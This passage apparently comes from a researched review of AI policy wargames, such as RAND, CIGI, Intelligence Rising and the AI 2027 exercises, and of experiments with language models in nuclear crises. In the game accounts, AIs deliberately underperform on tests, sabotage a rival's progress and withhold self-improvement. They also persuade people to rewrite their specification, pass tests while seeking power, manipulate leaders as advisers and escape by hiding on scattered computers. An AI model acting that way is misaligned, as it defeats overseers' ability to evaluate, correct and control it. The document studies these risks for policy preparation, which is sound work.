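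CIGI built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). From the 30 possible combinations, CIGI chose five, mostly extreme ones because it considered them harder for governments and more neglected. In the mildest, progress stalls. In the next, AI remains below human level in a few important respects but spreads through the economy. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one, several actors each control a superintelligence. In another, a single actor controls the only one, and in the last, nobody controls it.

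The second scenario includes a form of loss of control that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency would not have encountered. Companies and governments hand over more decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so, and people gradually lose influence over the result. This can happen even if each system works as its user intended. A country that held back alone would fall behind, so CIGI says limits on adoption might need international agreement. This may be the most useful version of the problem for officials, because ministries already make the decisions involved, such as whether software may refuse somebody a benefit without a person reviewing the case.

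CIGI also presents the race between companies as a cause of losing control of AI, a link missing from Mitre's list of five national security problems. In its scenario of uncontrolled superintelligence, some cautious companies build safe systems or keep dangerous ones contained, but more reckless competitors overtake them by cutting corners on control. CIGI tells governments to recognize that AI is more than a tool of the enemy or a tool for defeating the enemy, and that in this case "the AI is the enemy". The slogan is memorable but weaker than the account that comes with it, because it may encourage officials to look for an opponent when they should be looking at a company's safety tests.

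When one actor controls the only superintelligence, the danger is tyranny. In CIGI's versions of this scenario, that actor may be the American government, an American company, the Chinese government or a Chinese company. CIGI warns that a chief executive and a few allies could take control, as could a political or military faction. An American official would probably find it harder than a Canadian would to list these possibilities in an official briefing.

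Workshop participants suggested policies ranging from encouraging the use of reliable AI to arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers. The most drastic would prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process had judged the risk tolerable. CIGI doesn't say how many participants supported this proposal, and its final text does not necessarily reflect all their views.

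The report divides policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Better cyberdefense is a no-regrets measure, while the ability to stop anyone from creating superintelligence that people can't control is a necessary bet. CIGI argues that governments may have to pursue both kinds now, since they could run out of time to prepare the necessary bets. This points to a weakness in the no-regret list that Robot Insurgency's players drew up, because a group that limits itself to such measures will choose many good defenses but may leave out the one policy that would have prevented the disaster.

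### Employers, insurers and lost jobs

RAND has also invited people who would have to live with AI's effects but don't run foreign policy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, Shenk and colleagues, 2026) covers RAND's economic and social games, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. The players warned about lost jobs, worrying that the losses might come too fast for existing safety nets to cope.

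AI can put many accountants out of work even if it works perfectly, its owners obey the law and nobody attacks anyone. The concern about jobs among players in the RAND exercise suggests that they can worry about AI without a foreign enemy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the two scenarios is called Economic Crisis, which would naturally lead players to discuss jobs.

Exercises with business and civil society also led to some of the best recommendations in this field, though they are among the dullest. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combined observations from five RAND tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. They suggest that a small company using AI should name an executive responsible for it, list its uses of AI, sort them by risk, and make sure a person can override the system in important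 cases. Frontier developers could do more, including setting up formal routes for escalating warnings and documenting safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

A company that had done these things could answer many of the questions officials would ask in the first hour of a loss-of-control crisis, such as where the system was running and whom to telephone. Cibralic and colleagues also want large purchasers, investors and insurers to reward developers for managing risk well. This is promising because an insurer can refuse to cover a reckless company within a month, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. Insurers would be less useful against a danger so large that no company could pay for the damage, because the developer would go bankrupt before all the claims came in.

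The researchers drew these proposals from three kinds of evidence, so we can't tell how many came from players in the exercises. The same caution applies to RAND's work on AI-enabled cyberattack. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) provide questions to guide officials through possible actions in seven areas: private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. They call the attackers "malicious actors", which could include states or individuals, even teenagers. They recommend more wargaming, more AI expertise in government and stronger infrastructure.

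Their list could improve the options that fictional staffs give players, because a staff that works through all seven areas is less likely to offer mainly military ones. For scenarios with an uncontrolled AI, the list would still need an eighth area, which is changing what the system can reach. Private-sector engagement might cover this, but a busy staff could easily take that to mean arranging a meeting with the chief executive.

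### What AI companies rehearse

Companies are also running their own exercises. In October, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to be large, most likely a cyberattack that cut off access to banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that a major event would come within six to 12 months.

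This closely resembles the opening of Robot Insurgency, in which Smith and colleagues had players respond to a worldwide cyberattack. But the executives were preparing mainly for what Congress would do next. Their planners assumed that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI and would run into difficulties, including open-weight models that people have already downloaded and an economy that depends heavily on building AI infrastructure. According to Curi, the planning focused on educating members of Congress, and the companies wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after the event.

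Curi writes that the blame will start whether a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests or a criminal finds a new use for a model already on sale. A company worried about its reputation may need much the same plan for both, but they are very different crises for a government. Police can arrest the criminal, while the company may be the only organization that knows how to recognize the agents. An exercise that treats the cause as unimportant could prepare executives well for a congressional hearing but poorly for helping to stop the attack.

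It is fine for a company to teach Congress how its technology works, and Congress may need the help. But the European exercises suggest that Congress shouldn't rely on companies alone. Officials in those exercises were stuck because their information came from a developer with an interest in the outcome. American legislators who learn about AI mainly from companies preparing for a backlash would be in a similar position.

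The evidence about these rehearsals is thin. OpenAI told Axios that its teams prepare by working through a range of scenarios, which they do not treat as inevitable. This confirms that OpenAI runs exercises, but not that it rehearses a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi was interested in politics and doesn't describe a session, so the companies may also have detailed plans for containing their agents that nobody mentioned.

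### Why the exercises came out differently

| Exercise | Players | Scenario | Named threat | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | 119 officials, analysts and experts | AI-generated virus escapes by accident | The virus, plus states and groups seeking similar weapons | Biological surveillance, proliferation monitoring, intelligence |
| NTI in Munich | 14 international leaders and experts | Extremists engineer a virus with AI tools | A nonstate group | Guardrails and an international forum |
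| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 15–20 senior officials in each country | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival appears | Criminals | Agreed thresholds, independent evaluation, information from developers |
| Ottawa workshop | About 30 officials, researchers and industry staff | Five futures for 2030 | Misuse, conflict, tyranny or AI itself | International cooperation, with limits on superintelligence |
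| RAND's economic and social games | Government, business and civil society | Economic and social disruption | Rapid loss of jobs | Preparation before safety nets fail |
| AI companies' rehearsals | Company executives | Revolt after an AI catastrophe | Public and political backlash | Educating Congress and shaping legislation |

The table can't show whether nationality explains the differences, because the scenario and the players changed whenever the country did. Nationality is still a plausible explanation. Canada is unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, so Canadian officials have reason to prefer international agreements to racing. European governments rely on a few companies and may worry more about depending on them, while Americans are used to thinking about China.

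The scenarios, rather than national character, could explain most of the differences between the two groups. Each group might well have reached the other's conclusions if it had received the other's briefing. European officials discussed a national champion after the designers had included one in their scenario. In Cyber Surprise, Americans faced a Chinese cyber weapon and discussed how forcefully to respond.

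Player selection is a third possibility. NTI's exercise included two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that sells synthetic DNA, and one of its findings was that rules should not unduly constrain scientific benefits. That may be good advice, but a group of police officers might not have included it in a short list of findings. The organizers also influence which ideas are published. CIGI's workshop came from an initiative set up to advance international governance of AI, and the same initiative wrote the background paper and the report.

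The three European sessions come closest to a fair comparison, since they used the same scenario with similar kinds of players in different countries. Shamir and colleagues report that the same issues dominated all three. This is some evidence that the briefing matters more than the players' nationality, although the countries are neighbors and allies, and researchers writing one report about three sessions will tend to look for what the sessions have in common.

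A better test would be to run the FlowGPT scenario unchanged with senior officials in Washington. If they also spent the first turn asking whether they could trust the developer, that would show that American officials can think about AI without starting from China, and RAND's China scenarios would explain much of the difference. If they spent it asking whether Beijing was behind the criminals, the focus on China would be coming from the officials themselves.

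## Longer role-playing games with rival teams and an AI player

RAND's exercises have no rival team, and their players can't cause the loss of control they face. Longer role-playing games remove both limits by having other people play the rival governments and companies, and sometimes the AI. These games take about four hours, twice as long as a RAND session, so a team that neglects safety in the first hour may have to deal with the result in the third.

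### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), got the idea for Intelligence Rising in 2017 from a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and the other designers wanted to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible to people who work on policy in governments and companies. They define radically transformative AI as AI that could cause practically irreversible change across most of life, extreme enough to upset the usual measures of progress and well-being.

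*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop version in which two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. The states are typically the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the companies could be OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

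Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two open-ended policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. The research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. Every team commits to its choices before learning the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. The facilitator also keeps a running score of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, which roughly mean influence, military strength and strength in computer networks.

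The American team might offer China joint inspections of AI laboratories in the same turn that the Chinese team tries to steal an American model. The facilitator decides whether the theft works and whether the Americans notice. The next turn then begins with an offer of inspections and possibly an attempted theft that both teams know about.

A game often covers 10 to 14 years in five to seven turns, and a team gets two policy actions per turn, or at most 14 in such a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the limit creates an "attention economy". A government that uses one action on inspections has only one left for that two-year turn, while a real government can negotiate a treaty through one department and run a spying operation through another. Aggressive actions count toward the same limit, though, so it doesn't obviously favor either aggression or cooperation.

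Intelligence Rising is a wargame by NATO's definition, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a tabletop exercise. In the early free-form version, play usually continued until someone developed radically transformative AI. In the structured version, dice rolls partly determine how the game ends.

### What three facilitators remembered

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. An expert in elicitation, the structured questioning of people about what they know, interviewed the game's three senior facilitators. The interviews covered what decision makers should hear, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views.

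The technology companies usually raced one another. They emphasized safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies and governments tended to form blocs along national lines. Teams stole AI secrets from one another, which made cybersecurity critical to who was ahead. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The facilitators have grown more concerned about this over the years.

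The games also produced international agreements. These came mainly from national leaders, rather than from companies or anyone lower down, and were not always robust. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically, and AI development tended to follow no single path.

Forty-three games is a much bigger sample than the four to ten runs behind most of RAND's scenario reports. But the same three people supplied the evidence about every game, some of it nearly four years later, and three of the study's four authors had also developed the game. A facilitator's beliefs can therefore influence both how a game unfolds and how it is remembered. A facilitator who expects losing powers to attack will find a team's proposed attack plausible, allow it, and then remember it as something that losing powers do.

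### Findings or products of the rules

Intelligence Rising begins with conditions resembling a race, and CSER describes the game's teams as having conflicting objectives, so a race during play is little evidence that one would happen in the real world. The other patterns need checking one at a time, because the rules favor some of them much more than others.

With one American and one Chinese company in the game, the four teams can split into two pairs in only three ways. Each government can join its own country's company, each can join the other country's company, or the two governments can side against the two companies. If the teams paired off at random, national blocs would form a third of the time. Teams are unlikely to accept the second arrangement, and without it the share rises to half. National blocs would have to form well over half the time to reveal much about politics, and the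 facilitators were recalling patterns rather than reporting a count.

The choice of states matters too. *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 players by D. Scott Phoenix, also has the United States and China as its only states. A game designer who played it writes in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* that having just two "perhaps presupposes conflict between them". An earlier version included the European Union, but its players apparently found little to do. That may reflect Europe's real position in AI, or it could equally mean that the rules rewarded things Europe doesn't have. Later players couldn't find out which, because the designer had removed the EU.

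Any cooperation in such a game almost has to start with leaders, because the players are elected officials with their advisers, or chief executives with their management teams. Nobody plays the scientists who know their foreign counterparts, the civil servants who negotiate technical standards or the legislators who could demand a treaty.

Losing governments' use of force may be partly a product of the game's design and partly realistic. Every team has a score for hard power, and a government that has fallen behind in research still has its army, so using it is a natural choice. The game's ending makes this more tempting, because a team that attacks just before its rival deploys radically transformative AI may never play the turn in which it would suffer for having started a war. But real leaders might also believe that nothing after that point will matter, in which case the game represents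 their situation quite well. Whether they would believe this depends on whether coming second looks survivable, which Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy is meant to ensure.

Model theft depends less on the game's rules. Giving teams cyber power encourages them to use it, but copying a finished model is so much cheaper than training one that players would probably try it in any game that allowed it.

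The companies' habit of promising safety to governments and neglecting it internally looks most like a finding. They can spend their research effort on safety, and the scoring doesn't require them to mislead anyone. They do it because a rival might get ahead and because nobody can see their choices before the turn ends. Players may partly be imitating what they think technology executives are like, but the incentive also exists outside the game. An official who has watched a friendly colleague do this for four hours has a good reason to ask a developer for evidence instead of assurances. Officials in RAND Europe's exercises reached the same conclusion when they had only a developer's word about its model.

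There is also evidence that the rules don't fully determine the outcome. Players sometimes reach agreements in a game that starts as a race, so they can find a way out of it. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States, and that safety could sometimes still get priority if people counted it as part of national security. The rules are the same for a hawkish American team and a cautious one, so the players' ideas about politics must explain some of the difference in how they play. Experiments that change one rule at a time could help show how much.

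### What the designers say about its limits

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game. It is meant both to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk from AI, and these aims can conflict. A facilitator who wants players to leave worried has a reason to let a crisis develop, which would make the game a less reliable guide to how often crises develop. The designers argue that the game is still useful for exploration because players can attempt almost anything.

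They also acknowledge that the game's strategic focus keeps players from exploring cyber incidents or supply-chain failures in detail when these come up. This is a significant gap for loss of control, because a team can learn that somebody stole its model, or that a system malfunctioned, without asking which servers it is running on or who can revoke its access.

The choice of players also limits what the games can show. CSER says that successive cohorts of AI doctoral students and people at leading AI laboratories have used the game. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring it to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration. So the 43 games are better evidence of how technically informed people imagine governments behave than of how officials actually behave.

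Some of those players may not have been paying full attention. In-person games resumed only in 2022, so the study's earliest games must have been online. Gruetzemacher says online players tend to lose interest or answer their email. A distracted team is more likely to choose an obvious move, such as racing.

The game has changed since its first structured version. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, and says the designers have added victory conditions, simplified technology development and made unusual actions easier to resolve. The study leaves out games that used a "policy tree", a feature from 2023. If such a tree works like the one for technology, it would let players choose from a set of policies instead of inventing their own, and the recurring strategies might well be different. Victory conditions are an even bigger change, because a team that can win has a reason to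 want others to lose. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues tried hard to shorten the game, but he told Axios that "it just doesn't work". An abbreviated version still takes about three hours, which is more time than many senior officials will give.

### Putting a person in the AI's chair

In Intelligence Rising, the teams own the AI. Players can learn from dice rolls that an advanced system might turn out badly, but not how anyone lost control of it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, instead has someone play the AI in its game.

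The game is based on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows AI from 2025 to superintelligence and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, and the project has run it more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

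The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running a copy. Research in both countries is speeding up. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks that governments are unlikely to intervene seriously any earlier and that no AI company's security will be good enough to keep China out.

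Players in Intelligence Rising chose to steal, but in this game the theft and the race are already part of the scenario when play begins. This game's results therefore can't show that powerful AI leads to a contest between the United States and China.

Organizers can adapt the format to other subjects, such as farming, by changing the opening page and the cast while keeping much the same procedure. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes how organizers ran the exercise once unchanged and then rewrote it around animal welfare. At a session in Warsaw, players representing governments, AI laboratories, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners and funders negotiated for three hours over four rounds.

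In June 2025, the AI researcher Steven Adler described playing the AI in one of these games. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US President, another played the President's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at training its successors.

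Adler began by rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The resulting AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The dice reflect the project's view, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. They also keep the other players from knowing in advance whether the AI is hostile or friendly. If it were always hostile, experienced players would shut it down in the first round, and if it were always friendly, they would have nothing to worry about.

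Most games end with someone developing superintelligence. In some, the governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war.

These endings resemble the published scenario, but they don't independently confirm it, because the game and the scenario influenced each other. More than a dozen earlier exercises informed *AI 2027*, and the exercise now starts from a point in that scenario.

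### A cautious America and a cautious China

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, a recommendation to go with their forecast. In their Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One player has described a game with a similar scenario, in which the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the player expects the real one to be. The US government in the game led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily.

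The same player later took part in a variant in which China was instead the worried and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as people expect them to, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player attributes this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence. When it proposed a pause, China expected to lose the race without a deal, so almost any deal that gave it a share of the future was attractive. When China proposed one, the United States would probably have won without a deal. China couldn't even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

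The race model by Abraham and colleagues can make this more precise. Suppose, as before, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, but that the United States has an 80 percent chance of being first if both countries race. The worried government thinks a race would reduce its payoff by 30, and the unworried one thinks by 5. If both slow down, neither takes this loss. These numbers are invented.

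| What happens | The US expects | China expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, and the US is the worried one | 58 | 47 |
| Both race, and China is the worried one | 83 | 22 |
| Both slow down, with even chances of coming first | 70 | 70 |
| Both slow down, and the US is sure to come first | 100 | 40 |

If the United States is worried, it prefers an even deal, which gives it 70, to racing, which gives it 58. China accepts the deal because it gets 70 rather than 47. If only China is worried, the United States rejects the even deal because it expects 83 from racing.

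But the last row contains a deal that both should prefer. China could offer to let the United States come first if it went slowly. The United States would get 100 instead of 83, and China 40 instead of 22. In the variant, China couldn't make this offer because its role treated American dominance as unacceptable. So China had nothing to offer partly because of its role description, and only partly because of its weak position. A real Chinese government might have the same objection, and might not trust an American promise to go slowly once the lead was safe.

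Two games are also a very small sample. The AI's goals come from a random draw, so the AI that a cautious America faced may have been easier to live with than the one a cautious China faced. If AIs won half of all games regardless of who was cautious, a quarter of such pairs would still produce these results by chance. China also had little time, because the China game began about nine months before superintelligence. Another participant thought China might have done better by pressing for a deal sooner and more boldly.

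The comparison is still worth officials' attention because in both games the obstacle to slowing down was a leading country that saw no need to do so, whereas American discussions of AI often treat Chinese recklessness as the obstacle.

### What an AI player adds

When someone plays the AI, rivalry between states and loss of control become connected. In the China variant, the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals, and didn't need to escape containment to do so. Once the AIs were capable enough, every important person needed an AI adviser because everyone else had one, and the advisers could then influence all of them.

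This could defeat the safeguard provided by a specification, the document in which developers set out how a model should behave. An AI that follows its specification and accepts correction seems safe. But in the player's account, the AI could persuade people to rewrite the document to reflect what it wanted, and then do as it liked while following the rules. Players in Robot Insurgency faced an AI that had seized the factories. An official who has only seen that exercise might not recognize a loss of control in which people approve every step.

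The American companies in the variant did test their AI, but mainly for flagrant misconduct. The AI wanted power, but it passed because it had some ethical limits that ruled out such misconduct. During a power struggle inside one company, players also found that much depended on who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. An official should ask very similar questions in a real incident, and the players reached them because another player was exploiting the answers.

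A human playing the AI can also show the other players how little they can infer from its behavior. In one game, the Western side's AI was aligned, but only the person playing it knew. Whenever the other players tried to find out what the AI could do, its player announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The others were horrified and assumed the worst. Afterward, the AI's player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with AGI. A written briefing would probably have told the others whether the AI was safe, but in the game they had to decide without knowing, as a real government would.

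In another game, the American AI refused to improve its own abilities until people it trusted were in charge of the companies, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The other players had to decide whether an AI that sided with them against a rival was under their control. It plainly wasn't, but a team that was losing to China must have been tempted to overlook that.

### How clever the AI is, and who decides

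Adler pointed out the basic difficulty: "I'm not actually a superintelligence." A real one would probably have had better plans. The person playing the AI has half an hour a round, an ordinary education and an imperfect memory of how computer networks work. Players may therefore win the game in situations where a real superintelligence would have beaten them easily.

These games can also overstate what an AI could do. When a human player says that the AI persuades a general, nobody has to do the persuading. The facilitator decides whether it works, often in a hurry, and may allow it because a superintelligence presumably could. The player who described the two variants wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. Another player complained that the results of creative strategies depended on quick, improvised rulings, and thought a different, 90-minute AI game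 had taught about as much.

The designers' expectations about AI shape both these rulings and the rules. The designer who wrote about *The Endgame* wants a successor in which the AI players start out almost powerless and gain abilities with each new model until they are "virtually unstoppable". The designer argues that an even contest would be boring and unlike the real danger. That is a defensible view of how superintelligence might arrive, but a loss to the AI in such a game would reflect what the designer already believed.

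The dice similarly affect any tally of outcomes. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over in four games out of five and an aligned one never does. About 12 of 30 games will end in a takeover if the dice make half of all AIs misaligned, but only about five will if they make a fifth misaligned. The difference comes entirely from the chosen probability of misalignment, and nobody knows the true probability.

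Having one person play the AI also suggests that there is only one AI, when millions of copies might run at once with different instructions and goals. The China variant partly allowed for this, and AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. But one participant estimated that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90 percent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the game could treat the rest as minor characters. Whether that simplification is fair depends on who owns the data centers. In a test of *The Endgame*, players weren't sure whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models.

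*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player's account of a Washington game based on *AI 2027*, illustrates how hard it can be to separate a game's lesson from its assumptions. The room included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. The AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss, and the players did what many people would recommend: they shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have helped to find it.

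At the end of the game, the players concluded that they had lost, without playing out the defeat. They largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmaneuver everyone. Their slowness emerged during play, and it would matter even against a much weaker AI. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups proposed large-scale coordination but never had to find out how long it would take. The claim that a few surviving copies are enough to defeat humanity came from the players after the game had stopped, not from the game itself.

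## Controlled experiments on how a game's design changes its outcome

The players in that Washington game decided that they had lost to an AI hiding on a few computers. One game can't show whether another group would have caught it, or whether the same group would have done better with a different opening page. Experimental wargames can answer questions like these. Many groups play the same crisis, and the organizers change one feature of it for some groups, chosen at random. With enough groups, random assignment spreads hawks and AI specialists fairly evenly between the versions. If groups playing the two versions then act more differently than chance would explain, the change probably caused the difference.

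Groups in a controlled experiment are comparable only if they face the same events, so designers usually leave out an opposing team and write the later turns in advance. RAND's Day After exercises already have these limits, so they have most of the parts of an experiment, but they don't randomly vary the design between groups and compare the results.

### What one extra handout did

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used the method on a nuclear crisis, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State, whose equally strong neighbor, Other State, had seized a disputed region. Every team got the same briefing and learned from two handouts whether it had a hacking tool that could stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, and whether Other State had such a tool against Our State. The researchers randomly assigned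 teams to the four resulting versions of the game. Most teams wrote plans for two crises, first the seizure of the region and then an invasion in which Other State was considering a nuclear first strike.

The confident teams used nuclear weapons more often than the threatened ones. During the invasion, 21 percent of the teams that had only the hacking tool used them, as did 11 percent of those that had the tool and were also vulnerable to one. No team without the tool did. Much of the earlier literature had predicted that the threatened teams would be more dangerous, because a country that may soon lose its weapons has a reason to use them first.

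These percentages imply that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If half the teams had the tool and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had it is about one in 500, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. The evidence on nuclear alerts, which make forces ready to launch, is much weaker. In the first crisis, about 40 percent of teams with the tool went on alert, and 28 percent of teams without it did. If the 115 teams were split evenly, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is about plus or minus 17 points, so there may be no real difference.

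The two handouts described the tool in almost the same words, including the same doubts about how long it would work. Teams took those doubts seriously when the tool threatened them but mostly dismissed them when they had the tool themselves. In the invasion, a little over 30 percent of the teams without the tool wrote one into their plans. Players who can add a weapon that the briefing never mentioned can presumably add a rival state too.

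The players in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* were more like the officials RAND wants to reach. There were only 29, but each had at least ten years of national security experience. In early 2023, CSIS randomly split them into two groups, only one of which knew how far a rival nuclear power had built AI into its military and government. CSIS had fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the rival escalated no matter what the players did.

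Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to players' first responses, which parts of the rival's networks they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the last round, after the rival launched large conventional strikes, players who didn't know about its AI chose a more aggressive conventional response than players who did, and argued that they had to escalate to de-escalate.

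The evidence for this result is weak, although the result is plausible and matters for AGI exercises, where the AI's abilities are often the biggest unknown. CSIS made at least six comparisons. Even if nothing had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. CSIS also counted each player's choices separately, although players had discussed the crisis together. Suppose they sat in four rooms of about seven, and the correlation between the choices of two people in the same room was 0.3. The standard correction would then divide the number of players by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about ten people deciding alone.

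### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) split 214 national security experts into 48 teams to play out a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. They varied the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

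Only China's intentions had a detectable effect on what the teams did. The experiment is too small to show that experts pay attention to the rival and ignore the machine, a finding that would be a problem for exercises about loss of control. Each comparison had about 24 teams on each side, so it would usually miss even a 20-point difference. The teams also learned about the weapon and about China at different stages, when they had different decisions to make.

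Teams that received similar briefings could still behave very differently. Of the teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move, 94 percent did so again in the second (95 percent confidence interval 86 to 100), compared with 65 percent (50 to 78) of the teams that first tried to calm things down. An observer who has watched four or six sessions, as RAND's analysts had for some scenarios, may therefore have learned as much about the participants as about the crisis.

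The researchers also had three OpenAI models play the same game, with 80 simulated games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. The models were poor at playing particular people. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". These models are several generations old, and newer ones may well be better at playing assigned characters.

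The models did play differently when given orders. Human teams always received three priorities from the President: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. The models played both with and without them. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese boats more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. Avoiding escalation was only the third priority, and a model that puts the first two ahead of it has a reason to shoot early.

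### AI players that found a way out

Experiments with AI players have often ended in escalation. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI summarized an early experiment in which all five language models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

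League and Dawson (2026) expected a similar result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but didn't get it. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts had AI models play Red and Blue, nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways to de-escalate, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched.

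Red's objective ruled out compromise. Splitting the disputed land would have meant failure, so Red's apparent aggression may just reflect its instructions. China's role in one of the human games prevented a deal in much the same way.

League and Dawson warn that three versions with "just a few runs each" cannot show where escalation comes from. For example, if they ran the second and third versions three times each, all three games of the second might stay peaceful and all three of the third turn nuclear. Even if the objective had no effect, three nuclear games out of six would all fall under the third version by chance one time in 20. Payne's models also had specified goals and a menu of actions, while League and Dawson's at first had neither, and they don't know which difference mattered.

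Some of Payne's results suggest that the setup mattered a good deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The instructions could also push a model toward force. In one game, Claude reasoned that it had to press its advantage at once because it was the aggressor and had been warned that "this opportunity may not come again".

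The choice of model mattered too. In the same alliance scenario, Claude against Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, while GPT-5.2 against itself played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' escalation to the texts they learn from, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model may have learned how to win a crisis mainly from Cold War strategists but show it only when told to win.

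League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. This would be cheap and would separate the effects of these two differences between their games and Payne's. But more runs would not make the model a better stand-in for a person. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. In their Napoleonic games, for example, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

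### Who decides what happened

When players can attempt anything, someone has to decide whether it works. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes the usual methods. Rigid adjudication applies fixed rules and data, free adjudication relies on the umpires' judgment, and semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead umpire overrule them. Umpires can rule in private or in front of the players. The paper cites a German military handbook that requires rulings to be quick, consistent and transparent, so that players keep trusting the game.

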